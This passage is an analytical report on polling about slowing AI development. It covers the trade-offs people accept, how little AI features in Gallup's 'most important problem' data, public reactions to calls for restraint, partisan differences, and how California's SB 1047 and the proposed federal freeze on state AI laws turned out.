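This is well below the 80% in the Fox News polls, but it is an average over seven countries. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents also had to weigh who would write the rules and where they would apply. The alternative to safety, "strengthening technological innovation", is also more attractive than making mistakes or reducing safety rules. The experiment suggests that ordinary polls are lopsided partly because the alternatives they offer are unattractive.

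Left–right ideology did not affect these choices, although Americans split along party lines in polls that mention China. Rivalry with China may divide the parties more than the choice between safety and innovation does.

The experiment does not measure how much people would give up. Choosing a safety proposal did not mean agreeing to lower growth or later medicines, and respondents rated even the innovation proposals above the midpoint of the support scale.

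| Poll | Cost or rival goal | Caution | Speed or innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios (Harris), 2025 | Later breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Lead over China, as the rival goal | 80% | 19% |
| Balara (Fox News), May 2026 | Innovation, as the rival goal | 80% | 19% |
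| Politico, May 2026, MAGA Trump voters | China develops faster | 42% | 42% |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025, seven countries | Innovation, as the rival goal | About 60% | About 40% |

### A price in money

No published survey seems to have told a random sample that slowing AI would cost them a large, specific amount, such as $1,000 a year in lost income or a percentage point of economic growth. The nearest attempt was a reader vote, Newsweek's *Poll of the day* (2026), which asked whether controlling the technology boom should take precedence over economic growth. It was published on 6 November, after a fall in share prices that Newsweek put at $3 trillion. The introduction said that even Trump's critics would struggle to dispute his reasoning about the fall, and anyone who visited the page could vote, so the result could not represent the public.

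People may not see lost growth as much of a loss to themselves. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) described an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to speed up the economy but not to create jobs. Someone who thinks the gains will go to other people gives up little by agreeing to slow down. Costs can also be a reason for restraint. In a July 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters for Third Way, a centrist think tank, 62% wanted to make data centres harder to build because they strain supplies and raise costs.

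The same poll suggests that support for slowing AI has a limit. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Proceed with Caution* that 81% of voters thought AI was likely to speed up scientific research and lead to medical breakthroughs, and 76% wanted national standards that would protect people while keeping American leadership. Whittaker concluded that voters would trade some speed and innovation for safety but did not want to lose AI's benefits altogether. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, read the Politico results similarly. "They don't actually want to shut the whole thing down," he said.

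Economists have calculated what people ought to be willing to pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, but this doesn't show how people would answer a poll. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after a slang term for the probability of such a catastrophe, models a planner who acts in everyone's interest. The planner compares a rich world with safe, transformative AI to one in which the AI might escape human control. In one scenario, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth at least 70% of the rich world's yearly consumption. The calculation assumes that paying removes the risk completely, whereas real restraint would probably remove only part of it.

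A survey could randomly assign people to groups told that a slowdown would cost them nothing, $200, $1,000 or $5,000 a year, and find the cost at which support drops below half. With support near 60%, each group would need about 1,500 people to give the survey an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. The answers might still overstate what people would pay, because the cost is hypothetical.

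## How much does the public care about AI compared with other issues?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but few treat it as a leading issue. When Gallup asks for the country's most important problem, at most about 1% name technology of any kind. Before the November 2026 congressional elections, Americans put living costs well ahead of AI. The majorities for slowing AI are still real, but they affect elections less when people vote on other issues.

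Pollsters can measure salience with an open question that has no list of answers, and priority with a list of issues that includes AI. They can also ask how much people worry about AI from day to day.

### What people name unprompted

Gallup has asked the same open-ended question for decades: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Its interviewers telephone about 1,000 randomly selected adults each month and sort their answers into categories. People can name more than one problem, so the percentages usually add up to more than 100. No category is specifically about AI. The nearest, "Advancement of computers/technology", could also include complaints about smartphones or social media.

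Gallup (2023) interviewed 1,013 adults from 3 to 25 April 2023, starting on the day YouGov found 69% support for a pause. About two of those adults named computers or technology as the most important problem.

Later results look similar. Gallup (2024) found no more than 1% in any month from December 2023 to June 2024, and Gallup (2026) found the same for January to July 2026. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* continues the series to September.

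| Months | Named computers or technology | Named any economic problem |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022–April 2023 | Nobody or under 0.5% in every month | 29–46% |
| December 2023–June 2024 | 1% in March and April, less in the other months | 30–36% |
| January–July 2026 | 1% in April, under 0.5% in the other months | 25–37% |
| August–September 2026 | 1% in both months | 31–38% |

In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% named inflation or the cost of living, 11% named the economy in general and 10% named immigration.

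The open question can pick up sudden changes in what people are thinking about. After a school shooting in Nashville, the share naming guns rose from 1% in March 2023 to 7% in April. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April. Neither the release of ChatGPT nor the open letter of March 2023 caused a similar rise in the share naming technology.

The question can miss concern about AI. It asks about problems "facing this country", which may not make people think of a danger that is global or years away. Someone who thinks technology billionaires have bought the government might answer "the government" or "the gap between rich and poor". The number of people in the technology category is therefore a minimum for the number with AI on their minds, though the true number would have to be many times higher to rival inflation.

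### Worry in daily life

In April 2023 Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. An estimated 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. They wanted a clearer measure than YouGov's question about how "concerned" people were that AI might end the human race. They pointed out that "concerned" could mean thinking this outcome was likely, thinking it would be terrible, or feeling anxious about it.

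The public's lack of worry did not come from a belief that AI would stay weak. In the same survey, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. But only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

Much of the support for a pause came from people who worried little or not at all. In this survey, 51% of adults supported a pause and 28% worried a fair amount or more, so these less worried supporters were at least 23% of adults and 45% of all supporters.

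Age differences support the same conclusion. The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause but the least likely to think AI might cause extinction. That month, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 but only 30% of those aged 65 and over were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Older people may want a pause for other reasons, such as a general preference for taking new technology slowly.

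Elsey and Moss warned that worry could change with events or news coverage. Their 72% figure applies to the weeks after the March letter, and worry may well have grown since.

### AI on lists of threats and issues

How high AI ranks on a list depends on whether people rate each item or choose one. YouGov's respondents rated nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned:

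- Nuclear weapons: 66%
- World war: 66%
- A pandemic: 53%
- Climate change: 52%
- AI: 46%
- An act of God: 42%
- An asteroid impact: 37%
- A global inability to have children: 31%
- An alien invasion: 25%

One in ten people were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, including aliens, so people can say they are concerned in a rating question without much conviction.

Elsey and Moss instead asked people to choose the single most likely cause of extinction. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. AI came last of the five specific causes listed, behind a pandemic at 8%. The 46% and 4% figures come from polls taken within days of each other. They are compatible because a person can be somewhat concerned about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to end humanity.

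Nuclear weapons were the top extinction threat in YouGov's poll, with two thirds of respondents concerned that they could end humanity. In the same month, fewer than 0.5% of Gallup's respondents named war or the fear of war as the country's most important problem. AI may therefore rank low in the open question both because people rarely name remote catastrophes and because they think little about AI.

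Polls that ask people to rate a list of issues can't measure concern about AI if the list omits it. The Economist/YouGov (2023) asked 1,500 citizens in June 2023 to rate the importance of 15 issues, and AI was not one of them. Inflation rated highest, with 73% calling it very important, but even the lowest-rated issues, climate change and foreign policy, reached 46%. Since every issue rated this high, AI might have done well too without changing anybody's vote.

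Established lists of issues are also slow to add new ones. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) tracks 13 problems, including inflation, drug addiction and domestic terrorism, but not AI. It can show only problems that Pew also asked about in earlier years, so we can't infer from AI's absence how many people would call it a very big problem.

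In an AP-NORC survey shortly before the 2026 U.S. midterms, respondents put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). This is better evidence that AI is a low priority than its absence from other lists, because people had the chance to rate it.

Other election polls agree about what came first:

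- Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.
- Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities.
- PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported on election day that about 4 in 10 voters thought the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy.

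If each voter in the AP poll chose one issue, about 3 in 10 chose from all the others, including immigration, health care and war. Only a small part of that group could have chosen AI even if it was an option, and if it was not, the poll can't show how many voters would have chosen it. AI could still matter in a particular state, as data centres did in the Ohio Senate race, according to CBS News exit polls (2026).

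Concern about AI also competes with discontent over many other issues. The September survey by AP-NORC (2026) found that 73% of respondents thought the country was heading in the wrong direction.

### Has salience risen?

AI's salience has risen slightly since early 2023, by less than one percentage point on Gallup's measure. The change is hard to read because Gallup rounds its figures, so its tables show 1% once about 5 people in 1,000 give an answer. If 0.4% of adults would name technology, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least 5 of them about 37% of the time. The tables show 1% for technology in three of the first nine months of 2026, about what a steady share of 0.4% would produce on average.

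In the seven surveys from September 2022 to April 2023, the share of adults naming technology never reached 0.5%, and in three of them nobody named it. These results are consistent with a true share of about one adult in 1,000. That share may have quadrupled since then and still be under 1%. The 1% results in August and September 2026 might be the start of a real rise, but Gallup also found 1% in March and April 2024, and the share then fell back.

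Concern about AI rose far more in polls that asked about it directly. In the eight months to August 2023, the share of Pew's respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points, while answers to the open question about the country's main problems barely changed.

Gallup's categories give some clues about whether worries about jobs, bills or losing control of AI caused the small rise. Gallup would probably count fear of losing control of AI under technology, which has stayed at or below 1%, and fear of losing a job to AI under "Unemployment/Jobs". The jobs category was at 1% to 2% from September 2022 to April 2023 and at 1% to 3% from January to September 2026, so AI has not made jobs a noticeably more common answer. Even if everyone who mentioned jobs in September 2026 was thinking of AI, that would add only another 1%.

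Concern about electricity bills is harder to trace because it falls under the cost of living, along with rent and food. The share naming that problem was 20% in October 2022, 9% in April 2023 and 13% in September 2026. Changes in other prices could easily hide any concern about data centres raising people's bills.

Answers to prompted questions don't point to one motive either. Adults in AP-NORC's September survey gave about equal importance to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. The fastest change has been in opposition to local data centres, which rose 12 points in Annenberg's 2026 surveys. EconoTimes also cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community.

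Local data centre construction is therefore the most likely reason for the public to start caring more strongly about AI. Neighbours know where a proposed data centre will be, it may affect their bills, and they can object to it at a public meeting. None of this is true of a training run. But people can object to noise, water use or the price of power without having any view on how fast AI should develop, so opposition to data centres is weak evidence that more people care about the pace of AI itself.

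### An election with 1,000 voters

Suppose 1,000 people vote in an election between Adams, who wants to slow AI, and Baker, who does not. As in AP-NORC's survey, 640 voters think AI is moving too fast and 80 think it is moving too slowly. The other 280 think the pace is about right or have no answer. Each of these groups is evenly divided on every other issue, so without AI each candidate would get 500 votes.

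Most people vote on other issues. Say 5% of the 640, or 32 people, would choose a candidate because of AI. Half of them already support Adams, so Adams gains 16 votes from Baker. Say also that the 80 who want faster AI care much more, perhaps because they work on data centres or own technology shares, and 40 of them would vote on AI. Half of those already support Baker, so Baker gains 20 votes from Adams.

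| View of AI's pace | Voters | Would vote on AI | Change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 640 | 32 | 16 to Adams |
| About right or no answer | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| Too slow | 80 | 40 | 20 to Baker |

Adams ends with 500 + 16 − 20 = 496 votes and Baker with 504, so Adams loses despite siding with the 640 rather than the 80.

To win, Adams needs more than 40 of the 640 (6.25%) to vote on AI. If 10% did, Adams would gain 32 votes, lose 20 and win by 512 to 488. A campaign for slowing AI could therefore do more by making the issue matter to a few per cent of the people who already agree than by raising agreement from 64% to 70%. Under the original assumptions, 60 more people agreeing would gain Adams only one or two votes if they were as likely to vote on AI as the other 640.

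The intensity numbers are invented, and the 40 is probably too high. In Gallup's September survey, only about 10 in every 1,000 adults named technology as the most important problem, and they presumably included both critics of AI and enthusiasts. If all 10 voted to slow AI and nobody voted to speed it up, Adams would gain five votes, which would decide only a close race.

A minority that cares intensely about an issue can also influence politicians by donating, lobbying, volunteering or turning up at meetings, as well as by voting. AI companies have the money to oppose restraint in this way. People who live near a planned data centre can use the same methods to push for a local halt, and they may have more influence on a county council than thousands of people who tell a pollster that AI is going too fast.

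The example also assumes that Baker sticks to an unpopular position. Baker could promise safety rules too, and would lose little support if most of the intense voters cared only about preventing a halt to AI development. AI would then decide few votes, but the majority would get some of what it wanted whoever won.

### Low priority and the rules that pass anyway

Supporters of restraint can reply that hardly any technology or safety rule ranks high among the public's concerns. Gallup's table for September 2026 has 48 named categories, and none covers unsafe aircraft, medicines, food or cars, though federal agencies regulate all four.

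Respondents were as likely to name technology (1%) as national security, terrorism or the environment, all subjects of large budgets or long-standing laws. Nobody named Social Security, the federal pension programme, but voters would object strongly if a politician proposed cutting everyone's payments. People can have strong views on an issue and not name it because they think it is settled. The open question cannot show whether this is true of AI.

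Safety rules often pass without public pressure because voters broadly agree with them and leave the details to officials. Agencies also keep inspecting factories when the public isn't thinking about them. A law requiring companies to test powerful AI systems or report accidents could pass and be enforced in the same way, and majority support would make it a safe vote for politicians.

A law that substantially slowed AI would face stronger opposition than rules on aircraft maintenance, which usually let airlines keep growing. A moratorium would stop the most valuable work of some of the country's richest companies, and they can lobby against it all year while the public is mostly thinking about prices. Low priority among the public helps the better-organised side, so it is a bigger obstacle to a halt than to testing and audits. Testing and audits are also closer to what the public prefers,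 since a majority of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey chose mandatory standards over a temporary ban.

An AI accident could quickly make the public care more about the issue, as the Nashville shooting did for guns. People who already favoured slowing AI would then think about it more, and politicians would have to respond to them. Such attention can fade within months. The share of Americans naming immigration as the most important problem rose from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February, then fell to 8% by May.

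## Have calls for restraint drawn ridicule or turned the public against them?

None of the polls described so far asked what respondents thought of the people campaigning for slower AI, and someone can want slower AI and still think the campaigners are cranks. Better evidence comes from how people reacted to particular calls for restraint, and from experiments that measure how people's answers change after they see such arguments.

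Commentators and journalists mocked the best-known calls for restraint, in 2000 and in 2023, but there is little sign that the wider public joined in. In the experiments, average answers moved slightly towards caution or did not change. Democrats and Republicans now differ on the pace of AI, though the calls may not be the cause.

### How people answered Joy

Joy's 2000 essay got respectful news coverage. Markoff introduced Joy as "an unlikely prophet". According to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, Joy appeared on NPR, CNN, *Good Morning America*, Fox News and three other channels or programmes between 13 and 17 March. The host of *Good Morning America* mentioned a comparison with Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

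Joy made that comparison, as Virginia Postrel pointed out in *Joy, to the World*, published in Reason. Hers was the most scornful of the early replies, calling the essay childish and its proposals "breathtakingly naive, blinkered, and totalitarian". She argued that enforcing relinquishment would mean constantly watching every garage and basement on a planet of six billion people, when the American authorities could not find one alleged bomber hiding in the hills of North Carolina.

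Other critics disagreed politely. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, thought Joy had overlooked how society shapes technology. In the 1950s, futurists had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties then slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetically modified crops, as shoppers boycotted the products and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. They thought warnings like Joy's helped to set off such reactions, and said people should be grateful to him. In both examples, the public turned against the companies developing the technology, not the people who had warned about it.

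Wired printed about ten pages of replies to Joy's essay in its July issue. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to a mailing list whose members had attacked the essay, counted replies from 85 readers. The writer had expected them to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here" and was disappointed that most were generally favourable, at least praising Joy and the magazine for raising the subject. The publisher Tim O'Reilly wished that political leaders would be as moved by Joy's words as Edmund Burke had been by a speech at the Royal Academy. Even Kurzweil, who rejected giving up whole fields, wrote that relinquishment "at the right level" should be part of the response, because it would give people more time to develop defences.

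These letters are weak evidence about the general public. Wired's readers were unusually interested in technology, only those with something to say wrote in, and the editors probably chose which letters to print. But such readers should have been among the hardest people for Joy to win over, and the hostile writer had predicted they would side with Joy's critics.

Some of those critics worried that the public would believe Joy, not that it would laugh at him. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* accuses him of scaring a public "already unreasonably afraid" of technologies such as genetic engineering, and says that his unbalanced warnings could only slow progress. The mailing-list writer expected "relinquishment" to become a buzzword that every interest group would use to stop whatever it disliked.

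### Laughter at the White House

The pause letter and a harsher article by Yudkowsky both appeared in late March 2023. In 2001, Yudkowsky had argued against trying to stop AI, but he now wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt. In the article, which *Time* headlined "The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down", he warned that without a halt, "literally everyone on Earth will die".

Reporters laughed at that sentence in the White House briefing room on 30 March, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Peter Doocy of Fox News had first asked, without drawing laughter, whether the government would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre replied that an earlier White House document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, already addressed several of the letter's concerns, and that officials were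 working on a wider approach.

Doocy then quoted the sentence from Yudkowsky's article and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" People in the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on Doocy's delivery. When he said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was, she replied that the administration had seen the letter and understood its concerns. She later said, "We are taking this very seriously," but also called the quotation "pretty dramatic" and thanked Doocy for the drama. The transcript records laughter four times. The next reporter, asking about an American journalist detained in Russia, apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic".

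The reports of laughter are therefore accurate, but people were laughing partly at Doocy's deadpan question. They laughed at a prediction that everyone would die, and not at the proposal for a six-month pause, which Jean-Pierre answered seriously. Press coverage concentrated on the joke. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, reported the exchange for The Independent, and Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* presented it as comedy about a "looming robot apocalypse". (Mediaite also put the briefing on Friday, but 30 March was a Thursday.)

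Other criticism that spring and summer was more serious. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risks in public, discusses a *Nature* editorial that called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. A week later, The Washington Post quoted critics who thought such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". These critics objected to warnings of extinction. Many people who share that objection would still accept strict rules for AI, and some would want them sooner.

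Yet in polls over the following weeks, most people supported a pause, even when the question mentioned its critics. Journalists and editors who found the warnings funny or overblown evidently did not speak for most of the public. Some supporters may still have laughed at Yudkowsky's sentence, since they could have wanted a pause because of worries about jobs or fake images.

### Showing people the arguments

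Experiments can test whether warnings put people off. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran a small one on the website Prolific, which Rethink Priorities also used. Participants answered questions about a six-month pause on training systems more capable than GPT-4, read or watched one news item, and then answered the same questions again.

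The list of items included television interviews with Stuart Russell on CNN and Gary Marcus on CNBC, both about the need for a pause. It also included Yudkowsky's *Time* article, and an article and a video from Fox News. The average results across the groups were:

| Question | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI laboratories pause? | Yes | 24% | 39% |
| | Yes or maybe | 61% | 73% |
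| Should the government impose a moratorium if they do not? | Yes | 22% | 35% |
| | Yes or maybe | 56% | 69% |

At the start, 24% said yes, far below the support in other pause polls that month, probably because many cautious supporters chose "maybe". On the government question, "no" answers fell by 13 points and "yes" answers rose by 13, so a few people seem to have moved from opposition towards support.

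The results for single items are much less reliable. The study lists seven items, but its 300 participants, at 50 to a group, are only enough for six. After the CNN and CNBC interviews, 54% of each group wanted the laboratories to pause, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The only sign of backfire in the study was a drop in the share who said yes in one Fox News group, which two or three people changing their answers could have caused.

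Participants also rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause, from 0 to 10. The average rose by 1.5 points after the CNN interview and by the same amount after Yudkowsky's article, which had made reporters laugh. These were the largest rises in the study. The average rose by 0.1 and 0.3 after the Fox News items. The question did not ask which way people would vote, so someone who found the article absurd might have become keener to vote against a pause.

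The study has weaknesses besides its sample size. A commenter pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and that the researchers had not weighted the sample to correct for this. The study also had no comparison group that read something unrelated to AI. People who see the same question twice, with a warning in between, can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a similar before-and-after design for a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The audience had chosen to attend, so their reactions are a poor guide to how people respond to a warning they did not ask for.

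Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the *Nature* editorial's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three much larger experiments, also run on Prolific, between February and June 2024. They included 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

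Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was and how serious it would be.

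The headlines about existential risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone.

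Headlines about existential risks did not consistently make people care less about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistically significant after the correction. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

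These results count against one kind of backlash, in which warnings of extinction make people dismiss other concerns about AI. They are less informative about calls for restraint. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development and about policies for governing AI, but their main article reports only the ratings of risks and benefits. The ratings also don't show what readers thought of the people giving the warnings.

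Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not led people to take lasting action, possibly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect human extinction to their own lives. They argue that concern rises when messages are about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. Two of the team work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public, and another works for the agency Blue State, so they had a practical interest in finding the most effective message. Warnings that people ignore have failed, but they have not made people hostile. This fits the Gallup results, in which hardly anyone names technology as the country's main problem.

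All these experiments used written or broadcast material and measured reactions immediately or almost immediately. A campaign that blocks a road or insults chatbot users might provoke a reaction that a headline does not. The experiments also cannot show what happens to opinion after months of argument, when opponents have had time to reply.

### The gap between the parties

Backlash can also develop slowly if one party takes up a cause and supporters of the other reject it for that reason. In early 2023, there was no sign of this on slowing AI. Elsey and Moss found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in support for a pause that April, and in the AIMS survey a few months later, being conservative did not predict people's views on slowing AI.

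Labow reports that by September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

A change in opinion is only one possible reason for the contrast. A pause is a specific remedy, while "too quickly" is a judgment about how things are going. People tend to judge conditions more favorably when their own party holds the White House, and the president was a Democrat in 2023 and a Republican in 2026. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and some Democrats who said AI was moving too fast may have been expressing disapproval of him.

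Republicans' concern about the pace of AI seems to have risen slightly, whereas it should have fallen if they had turned against restraint. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% of all respondents thought AI was moving too fast. If the parties were about as close on that question as they were on the pause, the Republican share has since risen slightly, to 54%, and the Democratic share has risen by more than 25 points. The gap between the parties would then have opened because concern rose faster among Democrats. This comparison is rough because the two surveys used different wording and different kinds of sample.

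A proper test would need the same question asked of both parties over several years. Pew's question about concern and excitement comes closest, and its overall result was the same in June 2026 as in 2023. If Democrats became much more concerned over those years, other people must have become less concerned. That would look more like the parties sorting themselves than like the small rise in the Republican share in the rougher comparison. Breaking down Pew's answers by party for each year would show which is right.

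Democrats and Republicans are not yet divided on everything about AI. In AP-NORC's survey, they agreed on the importance of human control. One of the goals that did divide them was limiting environmental harm, an issue they disagreed on long before ChatGPT. Neither party has a clear advantage on handling AI. The Democratic Party was trusted more by 23% of adults and the Republican Party by 21%, while 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

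A backlash could still grow. If voters come to associate restraint with Trump's opponents or with environmental politics, some Republicans who now think AI is moving too fast may change their minds. In Politico's May 2026 poll, Trump's most loyal supporters were already evenly split on whether to put safety first if that meant letting China develop AI faster.

### Did the warnings speed AI up?

Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in Palladium magazine, that the real damage came from people who took the campaigners' warnings seriously, rather than from those who dismissed them. In this account, the campaigners inspired others to build superintelligent AI by spreading the belief that it was possible and immensely powerful.

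Much of the essay's evidence concerns the founding of the leading laboratories. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor adds that the danger was foreseeable. He writes that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement why their awareness campaign would not speed up AI research. By his account, both admitted it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risks.

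He expected the same thing to happen with governments. If campaigners convinced American officials that AI was the key to the future, he argued, the government would take over the research and develop AI for military purposes, as it had with every powerful new technology for a century. He also doubted that a delay would help, because he thought American institutions were getting less competent and would handle AI worse in ten years. He recommended repairing those institutions instead.

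The history is a better argument against raising the alarm about AI than against calling for restraint. The events at DeepMind and OpenAI happened when most people who worried about AI rejected calls to slow it. Thiel, Musk and Sutskever heard that AI would be powerful and that somebody careful should build it, which is close to the "selective support" that Yudkowsky recommended in 2001. By Landau-Taylor's own account, leading campaigners began to speak publicly against the laboratories only in 2022. It is also hard to know how much the warnings mattered. Computers were getting cheaper and researchers were making progress, so other founders and investors might have built similar companies a little later.

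His claim about governments has exceptions. The United States gave up its biological weapons, a precedent Joy cited in 2000, though Postrel pointed out that it kept vaccinating its troops and studying disease. In Brown and Duguid's account, the public also helped slow nuclear power, which governments had promoted. But Landau-Taylor says opposition to nuclear power led to more coal-burning power plants. Protesters can win and still make things worse, so turning people against AI would not show whether the campaign was wise.

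The experiments lend some support to Landau-Taylor's mechanism. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk made readers think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, and a general or an investor who believes this may want to own the technology. But ordinary voters seem to respond differently. In the Observatory's small study, people who had just read or watched such warnings became more willing to support a pause, and few voters in the Fox News poll of December 2025 chose racing China as the main goal. Landau-Taylor's argument therefore applies mainly to officials, investors and researchers, who might race to build AI even while most voters would prefer them to slow down.

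## Have politicians acted on the majorities?

Politicians have so far given voters who want slower AI part of what they asked for. Voters blocked data centres in nearly every town that put the question on a ballot, and the Senate dropped a plan to stop states from regulating AI. But California's governor vetoed a safety bill that most polls had found popular, and as of early December 2026 no American law limited how fast companies may develop AI.

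A decision that matches the polls may still have other causes, since companies, state officials and campaign groups were pressing the same politicians.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued a developer who broke these rules and caused a disaster.

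Polls on the bill gave conflicting results. In surveys by the AI Policy Institute that July and August, roughly 60% to 70% of Californians supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The institute's question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm. The Chamber's question described a new state agency, jobs leaving California, and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, although the $100 million threshold excluded nearly all small startups. Few Californians probably knew the bill well, so the polls mostly measured reactions to these descriptions.

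Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Technology companies also provide much of the state's tax revenue. Newsom risked few votes by vetoing the bill, because hardly anyone chooses a governor based on AI safety.

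In the same month he signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills, on subjects such as election deepfakes and the labelling of synthetic media. A year later he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. Public support may have helped keep the subject on the agenda after the veto, but two other things more clearly influenced SB 53: a report by experts Newsom had appointed, and companies' greater willingness to accept disclosure than liability.

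### The freeze on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters called this a moratorium, though it would have halted regulation rather than AI development. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

*Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a digest by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a May 2025 survey by the firm Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Nearly three in five likely voters opposed the freeze, including half of Republicans, and 81% agreed that Congress should not stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy online.

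The sponsor opposed the freeze, and its best result came from a question about children, an easier cause to support than state regulation in general. Senators were also hearing from people with more influence than poll respondents. Republican governors and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general had written to Congress to defend their states' powers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to keep her state's protections for musicians and withdrew from a compromise on a five-year freeze shortly before the vote.

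The 99 votes also exaggerate the opposition. The freeze was going to fail once the compromise collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it. Public opinion probably mattered mainly by making the freeze hard to defend in public, while state officials were mainly responsible for defeating it.

Supporters of the freeze tried again in November 2025, when some members of Congress wanted to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Public Citizen cites a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies in which 57% opposed the plan and 19% supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with about a third expressing no view. Congress left the measure out, and in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

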